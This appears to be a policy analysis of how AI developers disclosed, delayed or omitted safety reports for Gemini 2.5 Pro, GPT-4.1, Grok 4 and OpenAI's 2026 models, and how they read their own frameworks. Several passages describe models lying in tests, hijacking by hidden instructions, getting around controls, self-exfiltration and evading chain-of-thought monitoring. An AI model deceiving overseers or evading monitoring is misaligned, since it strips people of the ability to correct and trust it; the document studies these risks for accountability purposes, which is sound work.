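If an AI developer has a policy of never commenting on government tests or security incidents, readers should infer little from any one refusal. But the developer has to follow the policy even when the news is good. If it announces that one model did well in a confidential test and then declines to comment on the next model's test, readers can reasonably wonder whether that test went badly.

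### Questions put to AI developers

Most questions to AI developers come from people who can't require an answer. The table covers the common cases, assuming the developer hasn't separately promised to reply.

| Who is asking | Duty to reply | Consequence of silence | What silence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter or campaigner | None | Bad publicity at most | Very little |
| Civil-society survey | None | Perhaps a lower grade | Little, unless the developer used to answer |
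| Legislator, by letter | Usually none | Political pressure | Little |
| Legislative committee, by subpoena | Yes, unless it has a valid objection | Possible contempt proceedings | More, if it has no valid objection |
| European Commission, by formal request | Yes | A fine | More, but outsiders may never learn of it |

A member of Congress acting alone cannot compel a company to answer a letter, although a committee can issue a subpoena. Ignoring an ordinary letter is not a crime, but giving a false answer to a congressional investigation can be, so a cautious lawyer may prefer silence even if the true answer is harmless. The same caution applies to questions like those politicians and journalists asked Google about Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. A developer that publicly promised to provide the information is in a weaker position because of that promise, regardless of who asked.

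### Requests from the European Commission

The EU's requests for information come closest to meeting the conditions. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model for its documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Under Article 101, the Commission can also fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

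The Commission first used this approach in August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, asking about safety, security and how they train their models. If these were formal requests under Article 91, the recipients had to answer.

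The Commission has less need than a court to infer what a missing answer would have contained. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a model directly if the provider's information is insufficient, and it can penalise a refusal without proving what the provider was hiding. It has taken a similar approach to the online marketplace Temu. According to the law firm Sorainen (2026), the Commission's preliminary view is that Temu failed to comply with several requests about its EU activities, IT systems and business records, and may have obstructed an investigation by doing so. This accusation concerns Temu's failure to answer rather than the contents of its records.

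Outsiders can infer much less, because the Commission didn't say which companies it had asked. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, as explaining that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. A developer that has never mentioned a request may therefore have answered one in full, missed the deadline, or never received one. A request also isn't a sign of particular suspicion, since more than 30 companies received one.

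### The confidential American testing framework

In the United States, outsiders know even less about the government's testing of new models. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House had finalised a voluntary framework for the tests by the start of August but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part.

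Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that a developer submitted its latest model, and that one in ten participants would say so publicly. If the developer says nothing, the chance that it stayed out rises from 30% to only about 32%. Staying out would not show noncompliance anyway, because participation is voluntary. And if the developer did take part, its silence doesn't show how the model performed, since it has no duty to report the results.

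Some developers do disclose that they have submitted models for government testing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive". This is good evidence that OpenAI took part, but it reveals almost nothing about the result, because outsiders don't know what standards the government applied. If OpenAI released its next major model without mentioning a government test, the omission would be slightly more informative than another developer's silence because OpenAI has announced a submission before, though a single announcement is little evidence of a regular practice.

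The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has urged the White House to release the framework. If it were published, outsiders would learn what the government asks for and what a participant could reasonably disclose, which would give them some basis for noticing omissions. Publication would not reveal any company's results.

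## Safety reports that came late or not at all in 2025

In 2025 Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a prominent AI model without the safety report that critics expected. Google published its report late, OpenAI said it didn't owe one, and xAI took about six weeks to publish its report and never explained the delay. California's SB 53 was not yet in force, so critics relied on the companies' voluntary promises. Some also suspected the companies hadn't finished their tests, which is a more serious charge than publishing late and needs different evidence.

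### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, claiming that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists the promises that applied. Google owed a public report under the White House commitments because, by its own account, the model surpassed the industry's frontier. Under a voluntary G7 code of conduct from October 2023, it had agreed to report publicly on the capabilities and limitations of its advanced systems. In Seoul, it had agreed to explain how governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing its models.

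The table combines dates from Google's model cards, news reports and *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI.

| Date in 2025 | Days since release | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google releases the model as "experimental", without a model card |
| 2 April | 8 | A spokesperson tells Fortune that Google tested the model before release, but doesn't say whether any government did |
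| 3 April | 9 | Google's head of product for Gemini says there is no card because the release is experimental |
| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes a short model card |
| 28 April | 34 | Google adds the results of its dangerous capability tests |
| Late June | About 90 | Google publishes a longer technical report |
| 29 August | 157 | British lawmakers publish a letter of complaint, and Google says when the UK AI Security Institute received the model |

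The sources disagree on some details. Fortune described the first card as six pages and TIME as eight, while Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has a cover and seven numbered pages. The lawmakers wrote in their letter that the card came a month after the release, but the card is dated 22 days after it. TIME and Fortune both place the Seoul summit in February 2024, although the companies signed the commitments in May 2024.

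#### The "experimental" explanation

Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that Google had already run safety tests. According to TIME, she said the company released experimental models in a limited way to collect feedback and would publish a card when it launched the improved version. But Google had already opened this model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text exempts experimental models.

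Google's April card described the same model that people had already been using for three weeks, not an improved version. When Google updated the card in May, it explained in a footnote that the model it had called "Preview" in April was the "Experimental" one from 25 March. The "Experimental" label explains when Google chose to publish, but it doesn't show that Google had to wait.

A company might try the same argument under SB 53's exception for development and evaluation, but the exception would be hard to apply to a free product with hundreds of millions of potential users.

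#### Whether Google had finished its tests

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology suggested that the April card might be short because Google had not finished its safety tests, or because it had finished them but adopted a policy of withholding the results until it released the model to all users (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google said that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

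There is reasonable evidence that Google ran its ordinary safety tests before release. Its spokesperson said on 2 April that it had run internal development and assurance evaluations before release. In the April card, Google repeated that it had run evaluations and red-teaming exercises beforehand, and published some results on harmful content. These are Google's own claims, but they are specific, and no later evidence contradicts them.

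The timing of the dangerous capability tests is less clear. Google listed the tests in the April card without results, then published detailed results 12 days later. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on 9 May, reports that the model had not reached any of the company's critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. But the model had crossed an alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, an early warning that Google sets well below the critical level. It solved four of 12 hard challenges on a new cybersecurity benchmark.

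Google gave no dates for these tests. It said its evaluations of the earlier Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. It also said it tests models at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in capability, but not necessarily before each release. This suggests a third explanation, that Google ran its ordinary tests before release and some of its dangerous capability tests afterwards, which its framework may have allowed. In that case, it could have learned about the cyber alert only after millions of people had access to the model.

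The May card also omits the earlier statement that the evaluations took place "prior to release". This is weak evidence that they came after release, since an editor may have just shortened the sentence, but it is a good reason to ask Google for the dates. If the dangerous capability tests did come later, Google kept its Seoul promise to assess risks before deployment only if an inference from an older model counts as an assessment.

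#### The question about government testing

Fortune had asked whether the British or American government's AI institute had evaluated the model. Google's spokesperson answered the question about internal tests but not this one, which made the silence more informative than a general refusal to comment. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute, so it could easily have said so if it had done the same again.

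Suppose Google had an 80% chance of mentioning a pre-release British test if one had taken place, and no chance if none had. Its silence would then have a likelihood ratio of 5, enough to raise the probability that there was no such test from 50% to 83%. A reader who suspected this in April would have been right, as Google told TIME in August that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute only after the release.

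People outside Google did test the model at some point. Google's 28 April update mentioned outside testers without naming them. Google later told TIME that they included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but TIME doesn't report when they received the model. It is also unclear from Google's answer, as TIME reports it, whether the American institute tested the model.

#### The lawmakers' letter

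PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, particularly the promise in paragraph VIII to explain the role of governments and other outsiders. It asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to set a timetable for future safety reports, and to name the outside testers of each release and say when they did their work. Sixty British parliamentarians had signed the letter when it was published, and the total later reached 63. TIME published Google's answer on the same day as the letter.

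Google replied that it was keeping its promises. It said that "as part of our development process" its models undergo safety checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the statement without mentioning that UK AISI received the model after release. Someone who read only that article could easily think UK AISI had checked the model before the public used it. Google's statement may have been literally true, but it was close to a half-truth because it left out the timing.

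Critics are right that Google was late, although it missed no written deadline. They have a stronger case under paragraph VIII, because Google had promised an explanation, had no confidentiality exception, and left a direct question unanswered for almost five months. PauseAI calls this an explicit violation. Google could reply that paragraph VIII sets no deadline and that it eventually answered, though through a journalist.

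The evidence doesn't support the claim that Google released the model untested. PauseAI accuses Google only of violating the "spirit" of its promise to assess risks before deployment. That promise calls for outside evaluations "as appropriate", so Google didn't clearly break it by giving the British institute the model late.

### GPT-4.1

OpenAI had also signed the White House and Seoul commitments, which apply only to the most powerful models. It released GPT-4.1 in mid-April 2025 without a system card and said it didn't plan to publish one. According to Kahn and Nolan, OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because it scored lower on many benchmarks than OpenAI's reasoning models, including o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

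Google had accepted that it should publish a card but disputed when, whereas OpenAI claimed that it had no duty to publish one for GPT-4.1. Outsiders can test much of OpenAI's claim without knowing what the company did in private, because the claim depends on the wording of the promises and on how GPT-4.1 compared with other models.

The comparison mostly favours OpenAI. Google's May card includes a table of benchmark scores, largely from the developers themselves.

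| Model | Difficult science questions | Fixing real software problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 66.3% | 54.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 83.3% | 69.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.2% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March version) | 84.0% | 63.8% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were already available when OpenAI released GPT-4.1, and both did much better than it. OpenAI's o3 did too, though a critic could object to that comparison because o3 wasn't released until 16 April, after GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 therefore doesn't seem to have met the Seoul definition of a frontier model.

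OpenAI's obligation to report on GPT-4.1 under the White House commitments depends on whether "current industry frontier" means the frontier in July 2023 or the frontier when a model is released. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, so it owed a report under the first reading but not the second. The second reading is more natural, because the first would eventually require companies to report on every cheap model that outperformed GPT-4. The G7 code refers to "advanced AI systems", which is arguably broader than "frontier", but a company could meet much of its promise to report on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses without publishing a full system card.

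OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in the same week. Under the revised version, OpenAI would evaluate frontier models it planned to release externally and publish results for major deployments. OpenAI could argue that GPT-4.1 was neither a frontier model nor a major deployment. The second claim is harder to accept, because GPT-4.1 was a new model family that OpenAI promoted as an improvement on an existing one. But OpenAI had considerable room to decide what counted as major, so this doesn't establish that it broke the framework.

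The revision also removed persuasion from the risks that OpenAI would assess before release, so the lack of a persuasion section in a later system card would no longer be a sign that OpenAI had skipped a test its framework required.

A model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. OpenAI had found that GPT-4o posed some risks, but that they were below its threshold for considering the model unsafe to release. Kahn and Nolan point out that the public couldn't tell whether the more capable GPT-4.1 had crossed that threshold. OpenAI's report on o3 gave readers a rough guide to GPT-4.1's risks, because a model that is weaker on most tests is likely to be less dangerous too. But Bankston warned that even versions of the same model can behave quite differently after further training, and GPT-4.1 and o3 were separate models.

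The best explanation for the missing card is therefore that OpenAI had no duty to publish one, at least under the Seoul text. This also makes the omission almost useless as evidence about testing. Critics have a better case against the rule that let OpenAI decide whether its own model was covered.

### Grok 4

Elon Musk's company xAI had never signed the White House commitments, but it had made the same Seoul promises as Google and OpenAI. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4* page for cloud customers. xAI couldn't easily use OpenAI's argument, because it claimed that Grok 4 achieved state-of-the-art results on difficult benchmarks.

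xAI published no safety results with Grok 4. Nolan (2025) reported on 17 July, in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, that the company also didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether a system card existed or would appear. Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of safety reporting "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly.

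The nearest thing to an explanation came from Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI. He denied that the company had done no safety testing and wrote on X that it had run "dangerous capability evals". Hendrycks was in a position to know, and a false denial would have damaged his reputation. But his statement left open which tests the company had run, how the model had performed and whether the tests came before the release.

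#### When the model card appeared

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, 42 days after the release. TIME nevertheless reported on 29 August that xAI had yet to publish any safety report for Grok 4. The likeliest explanation is that TIME missed the card or relied on research from before it appeared. A later xAI model card links to the Grok 4 card at an address that includes the August date. But the card is marked "last updated", and the date on a file doesn't prove when the public could first read it. If TIME was right, the delay was more than seven weeks.

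#### What the card contained

xAI reported results on three subjects: how readily the model helped with harmful requests, whether it had tendencies such as lying, and whether it had knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. With its safeguards on, Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests in xAI's main test. On a set of questions designed to tempt models to lie, it lied 43% of the time.

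xAI called Grok 4's expert-level biology capabilities the area of highest concern. With safeguards removed, the model's two versions scored 60% and 71% on a test of practical virology problems, compared with 22% for human experts. xAI had added filters to block requests related to biological and chemical weapons. It judged that, with its safeguards, the model presented a low overall risk of malicious use and loss of control. It explained why it had not tested for radiological or nuclear capabilities. It cited outside testing of the model's hacking ability but did not name the testers.

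The biology result fits the prediction that companies are slower to publish worrying findings. But it doesn't show that xAI delayed the card for that reason, since a company with little experience writing such reports might also take six weeks.

The card also doesn't establish what xAI did before 9 July, because it gives no test dates and describes the versions "now available" to customers in August. After the launch, Grok 4 gave offensive answers about its own name and searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own, and xAI changed the model's standing instructions. The low rate of harmful answers depended partly on those instructions, since xAI found that adding its refusal policy to them greatly reduced such answers. Someone who used Grok 4 on its first day may therefore have had a less safe product than the one the card describes.

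Microsoft's evaluations found Grok 4 less aligned than other models it tested and offered through the same service, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. These results don't necessarily contradict xAI's figures, because the two companies may have used different questions and settings, but they show that a developer's own report isn't enough to settle how safe its model is.

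The model card shows that xAI did some testing, but the company may still have done too little before release. It has not explained the delay. There is no sign that it thought the Seoul promises didn't apply, and confidentiality can't explain why it withheld in July what it published in August. The remaining explanations are that the tests or the report weren't ready, or that publishing wasn't a priority.

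### How the three cases compare

On release day the three omissions looked alike. Later evidence gave them different meanings.

| Model | Delay before a safety report | Developer's explanation | Best-supported reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 days for a short card, 34 for dangerous capability results | "Experimental" release | Late publication after ordinary tests; timing of dangerous capability tests unknown |
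| GPT-4.1 | No system card planned | "Not a frontier model" | Probably no duty under the Seoul text; debatable under the others |
| Grok 4 | About six weeks | None from the company | Late publication; amount of testing before release unknown |

The initial gaps were weak evidence of skipped tests, partly because such gaps were common. TIME notes that OpenAI's Deep Research tool, released in February 2025, also went 22 days without a safety report, although the company said it had tested the tool rigorously. xAI's silence about Grok 4 was less informative because the company had released earlier Grok models without publishing any safety tests, though that history does not reflect well on xAI.

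Questions from journalists produced more useful evidence. OpenAI responded with a reason that anyone could check against the commitments. Google claimed that it had tested Gemini before release but didn't answer the question about governments, and that omission pointed to a real gap. xAI's failure to reply revealed less, because a company that ignores every question doesn't show which ones have awkward answers.

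The documents that Google and xAI eventually published showed that both companies had done substantial testing by the time of publication, and included some results that a company might have preferred to keep quiet. But neither company dated its tests, so outsiders still can't tell how much each knew when it released its model. The lawmakers' request for testing dates was narrower than their accusation of a "breach of trust", but an answer would have resolved the most important question about both models.

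### What the developers did next

Google was faster with the next version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled 6 May, and updated the model card on 9 May. It relied largely on its tests of the March version and repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November and published a model card and a separate report on its dangerous capability tests that same month.

OpenAI published a safety report the same day it released GPT-5 in August 2025, according to TIME. It has continued to publish system cards for major models in 2026, and critics now focus on what those cards leave out.

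xAI changed its practice the most. It published xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) in September, stating that it had evaluated the model before release, which it had not said in the Grok 4 card. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) followed in November. On 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) updated its safety framework and stated that it complied with the law. It has since published cards for Grok 4.20, Grok 4.5 and, in August 2026, Grok 4.6. The change began before SB 53 became law, so the statute can't be the whole explanation, though xAI may have been preparing for it.

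Regular publication hasn't removed every gap. xAI wrote in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) that it had given outside evaluators an early version of the model, but it neither named them nor reported their findings separately. It compared Grok 4.20 with Grok 4 in its tables on loss of control and dangerous capabilities, but not in its table on malicious use. Comparing the card with Grok 4's shows that the rate at which the model carried out harmful multi-step tasks rose from 14% to 30%, and the success rate of attacks that hijack the model with hidden instructions rose from 2% to 33%.

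These figures may not be fully comparable, because the Grok 4 results depended on particular safety instructions and xAI may have run the later tests differently. xAI also disclosed an unfavourable comparison in another table, which showed that Grok 4.20 was twice as likely as Grok 4 to cooperate with misuse when its standing instructions encouraged it to. But the missing column would have contained two of the largest apparent declines in the card, and readers could find them only because xAI had published the Grok 4 results the year before.

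## The disputes over what OpenAI's 2026 system cards left out

OpenAI published system cards for its major models in 2026, so critics shifted from asking where the cards were to asking why they lacked particular statements. The Midas Project, the watchdog behind the Seoul Tracker, twice accused the company of breaking SB 53. In February it said OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. In September it said OpenAI had released three models without the risk ratings described in the company's newest framework. Both accusations rely on SB 53's rule that a large developer must follow its own framework, so they depend mostly on what OpenAI had promised.

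### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment safeguards

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model can reach a High or Critical level in each of three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, the first time it had done so at a launch. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but it could not rule this out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its hacking benchmarks.

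OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires strong security controls and safeguards against misuse by customers for a model rated High in cybersecurity. For "large-scale internal deployment", it also requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems. OpenAI also promises in the framework that when a model is beyond a High threshold, it will publish information about the safeguards it has put in place.

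A reader of the framework would therefore expect the card to describe safeguards against misalignment. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI didn't appear to have implemented those safeguards before deploying the model.

The card does discuss the subject. OpenAI wrote that it had been monitoring its staff's use of its Codex models for five months, and that the results suggested GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment. But the monitoring was asynchronous, so the model could keep acting while a check was under way. OpenAI acknowledged that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on the risks of internal use.

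That admission rules out two common explanations for an omission, that OpenAI had overlooked the subject or that it was keeping finished safeguards secret. OpenAI did withhold some details of its safeguards against misuse because it thought the details could help attackers, but it described its misalignment safeguards as unfinished and argued that it didn't need them yet.

#### What "in conjunction with" applies to

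OpenAI argued that a High cybersecurity rating calls for misalignment safeguards only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which the framework defines as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough to complete something like a cyberattack. In a note in the card, OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that the safeguards were necessary regardless of the model's autonomy. It promised to clarify the wording in future versions of the framework.

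The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" does appear in the framework, in the table column that describes the risk. OpenAI explains there that a model with that capability that could also bypass sandboxing or monitoring might compromise the company's ability to manage all its other risks. The next column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". OpenAI can argue that this risk requires both capabilities, and that a risk-specific safeguard is unnecessary when the risk is absent.

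However, the safeguards column contains no such condition, and other parts of the framework fit the Midas Project's reading better. A separate table covers capabilities that OpenAI was still researching, including long-range autonomy. For models with that capability, OpenAI requires a "misalignment" safeguards report if they have also reached High in any category. This rule already covers a model with both long-range autonomy and a High cybersecurity rating, so the extra requirement in the cybersecurity row would add little under OpenAI's reading. It makes more sense if it also applies to models without long-range autonomy.

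The framework also lists arguments that OpenAI could use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, including "Lack of Autonomous Capability". If a model can't do much on its own, OpenAI could say so in its safeguards report, and the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, could judge the claim. On this reading, OpenAI would still need to write the report, though low autonomy would make it easier to write.

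Critics didn't accept that the text was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, accused OpenAI of using ambiguity as an excuse for neither following nor updating its plan, and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. That would have been easy, since SB 53 lets developers revise their frameworks.

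The Midas Project has the better reading of the text, but OpenAI's isn't absurd. SB 53 has no special rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but only from its ban on misleading statements. An honest misreading would therefore not clearly excuse a failure to follow the framework, although it might reduce the penalty.

#### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

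Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed to know whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan the model "did not demonstrate" it in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But OpenAI had acknowledged in the card that it had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't definitively show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

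The card contains evidence for both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI interpreted its performance as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make new findings after tens of hours of work on difficult hacking tasks. But it solved none of the challenges in a benchmark by Irregular that tests whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage attacks.

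OpenAI applied different standards of proof to cybersecurity and long-range autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of capability, but treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that capability. If a test is too weak to detect autonomy reliably, a negative result is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

The definitions of High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy also overlap. A model can qualify as High in cybersecurity by automating attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets, and the framework's example of long-range autonomy is a cyberattack. OpenAI wrote that it couldn't rule out such automation, so it is hard to see how it could be confident that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI could reply that a campaign lasting weeks, including deceiving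 people when necessary, requires more than a simulated attack does.

The open questions are whether the framework required the safeguards and, if OpenAI's reading of it is right, whether the company's evidence about autonomy was good enough.

### The three releases without risk tiers

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices met legal requirements in California and Europe. It released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, none of the system cards for these three releases mentions the risk tiers in the new framework. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the California law, SB 53, at least three times.

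The May framework matters legally because OpenAI designated it as the safety framework that SB 53 requires. It covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which means that people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Forlini describes it as a commitment to assess each new model in all four categories and assign it a tier from one to three in each, but OpenAI's wording is weaker and less consistent.

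#### Whether OpenAI promised to assign tiers

OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". This wording lets the company decide that a tier is inappropriate for a particular risk or model. If the document contained nothing else about tiers, OpenAI would have promised very little.

The section on deciding whether a risk is acceptable is firmer. OpenAI writes that "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when assessing whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. It also writes that covered models undergo evaluations before deployment to estimate whether they have reached a new tier. Doing this would be difficult without at least a provisional view of which tier a model is in. OpenAI can still point to the earlier qualification, and to its statement that each decision is a "holistic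 judgment" based on all the evidence.

OpenAI might also argue that these sentences describe its usual practice and promise nothing. That argument is weak under SB 53, which requires a developer to describe its approach in a framework and then comply with that framework. If descriptions weren't binding, a company could avoid the duty to comply by writing its whole framework in the present tense.

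#### Whether it promised to publish them

OpenAI never explicitly promises to publish a model's tier. In the section on model reporting, it says it documents the results of its risk assessments in a Safety and Security Model Report, and adds, "We also publish details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting". Those details could include the tier, or they could be only test scores or descriptions of safeguards.

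The same section equates the Model Report with the "Transparency Reports" required in California, which creates a difficulty for OpenAI. Developers send the Model Report to the EU's AI Office in confidence, but California's report has to be public. The word "also" suggests that OpenAI doesn't normally publish the Model Report, so the system card has to contain whatever California requires.

SB 53 requires a summary of risk assessments and their results, but the summary doesn't have to state a tier from one to three. OpenAI could comply by explaining in ordinary words what it assessed and what it concluded. The Midas Project therefore has a weak case if it relies only on the missing tier labels. It has a better one if the system cards lack a summary of an assessment that the framework describes, which may be true for some of the four categories and not others.

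### What is missing in each category

The cyber tiers closely follow the Preparedness Framework. Tier 2 uses most of the High level's language, including the automation of complete attacks against reasonably hardened targets. Tier 3 repeats the Critical level almost word for word. It covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

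OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, so anyone with both documents can work out that it belongs in tier 3. Leaving out the cyber tier conceals almost nothing, though it may be untidy. An enforcer would struggle to show that the public had lost important information.

The tiers for biological and chemical weapons also translate into Preparedness Framework levels. Tier 2 matches High, since both describe a model that can give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat, and tier 3 corresponds to Critical. If a card contains a biological and chemical determination under the framework, readers can look up the matching tier.

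In OpenAI's framework, the definitions of tiers 2 and 3 cover only biological and chemical threats, although the category's name also includes nuclear and radiological ones. OpenAI explains in the framework that nuclear weapons development can't be fully studied outside a classified setting and that it is still developing ways to assess these risks. The lack of a nuclear tier in a system card is therefore not a sign that OpenAI skipped a test it had promised.

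The allegation that OpenAI failed to assign tiers in all four categories is wrong about harmful manipulation, because OpenAI's section on that risk contains no tiers. OpenAI does write that "this risk tier is subject to further research", but it calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand. SB 53 does not require a summary of any assessment of manipulation either, because manipulation falls outside the statute's definition of catastrophic risk.

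Loss of control has three tiers and falls within SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but no rating in the Preparedness Framework corresponds to it.

| Category | Tiers in the May framework | Nearest rating in the Preparedness Framework | What readers lose without a published tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | High matches tier 2; Critical matches tier 3 | Almost nothing |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three, defined mainly for biological and chemical threats | The same match, for biological and chemical threats only | Little, if the card gives the rating |
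| Harmful manipulation | None | None | Nothing |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly exploratory | Self-improvement, which overlaps only in part | OpenAI's overall conclusion |

### Loss of control and the Astra system card

The loss-of-control tiers are based on both a model's general ability and its ability to escape oversight. In tier 1, a model is worse than human experts at complex tasks and deceives people only in narrow tests that strongly prompt it to. In tier 2, its work is broadly equivalent to an expert's, and it can reliably evade many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). In tier 3, it surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

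The Preparedness Framework's AI self-improvement category partly addresses loss of control, since a model that speeds up AI research could become harder to control. But OpenAI defines the category's High rating by how much a model helps the company's researchers. A model could help them a great deal without being able to hide anything from them, so the rating can't substitute for a loss-of-control tier.

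OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that, in realistic browsing and office tasks, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as getting around controls or making unauthorised transactions. It also reported that Astra's chain of thought had become harder to monitor, which Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes as a measurable decline. OpenAI wrote that it took the trend seriously and that the trend showed the need for ways to check a model's alignment beyond reading its reasoning.

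The tiers mostly concern what a model is capable of, whereas the favourable findings about Astra concern how it tends to behave, and a model that rarely gets around controls might still be able to. The unfavourable findings about monitoring are closer to the definition of tier 2, but they don't place Astra there. Overseers may learn less from a model's written reasoning because it has learned to hide its plans or because it writes less down.

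Findings like these are only part of the risk assessment the May framework describes. OpenAI would also have to estimate the severity and probability of the harm, compare the model with the tiers, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a card reported only the test results, readers would have to decide that for themselves. Forlini reports that the cards have no section for the framework's loss-of-control category, though a summary could appear under another heading.

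OpenAI's wording makes an unreported assessment hard to defend. OpenAI states in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it did this for Astra, SB 53 requires a summary of the assessment and its results. If it didn't, it failed to follow the framework, and its claim to make such estimates could also be misleading. Its best defence would be to show that the card's alignment and monitoring sections together already summarise its conclusions.

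#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53 and that it shared its findings through its system cards and safety frameworks. It added that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, while the May framework explained how its practices aligned with specific regulatory requirements. That description closely follows the wording of its May announcement.

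The reply implies that OpenAI regards the second framework mainly as an explanation of work it does under the first. That is a reasonable answer for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical weapons, where the ratings match, but not for loss of control, where the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent rating. In February OpenAI had given the Midas Project a specific reason that outsiders could check against the text. Its September reply doesn't show whether the company had assigned tiers privately, decided that they weren't practicable, or never considered them.

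#### Why the tier might be missing

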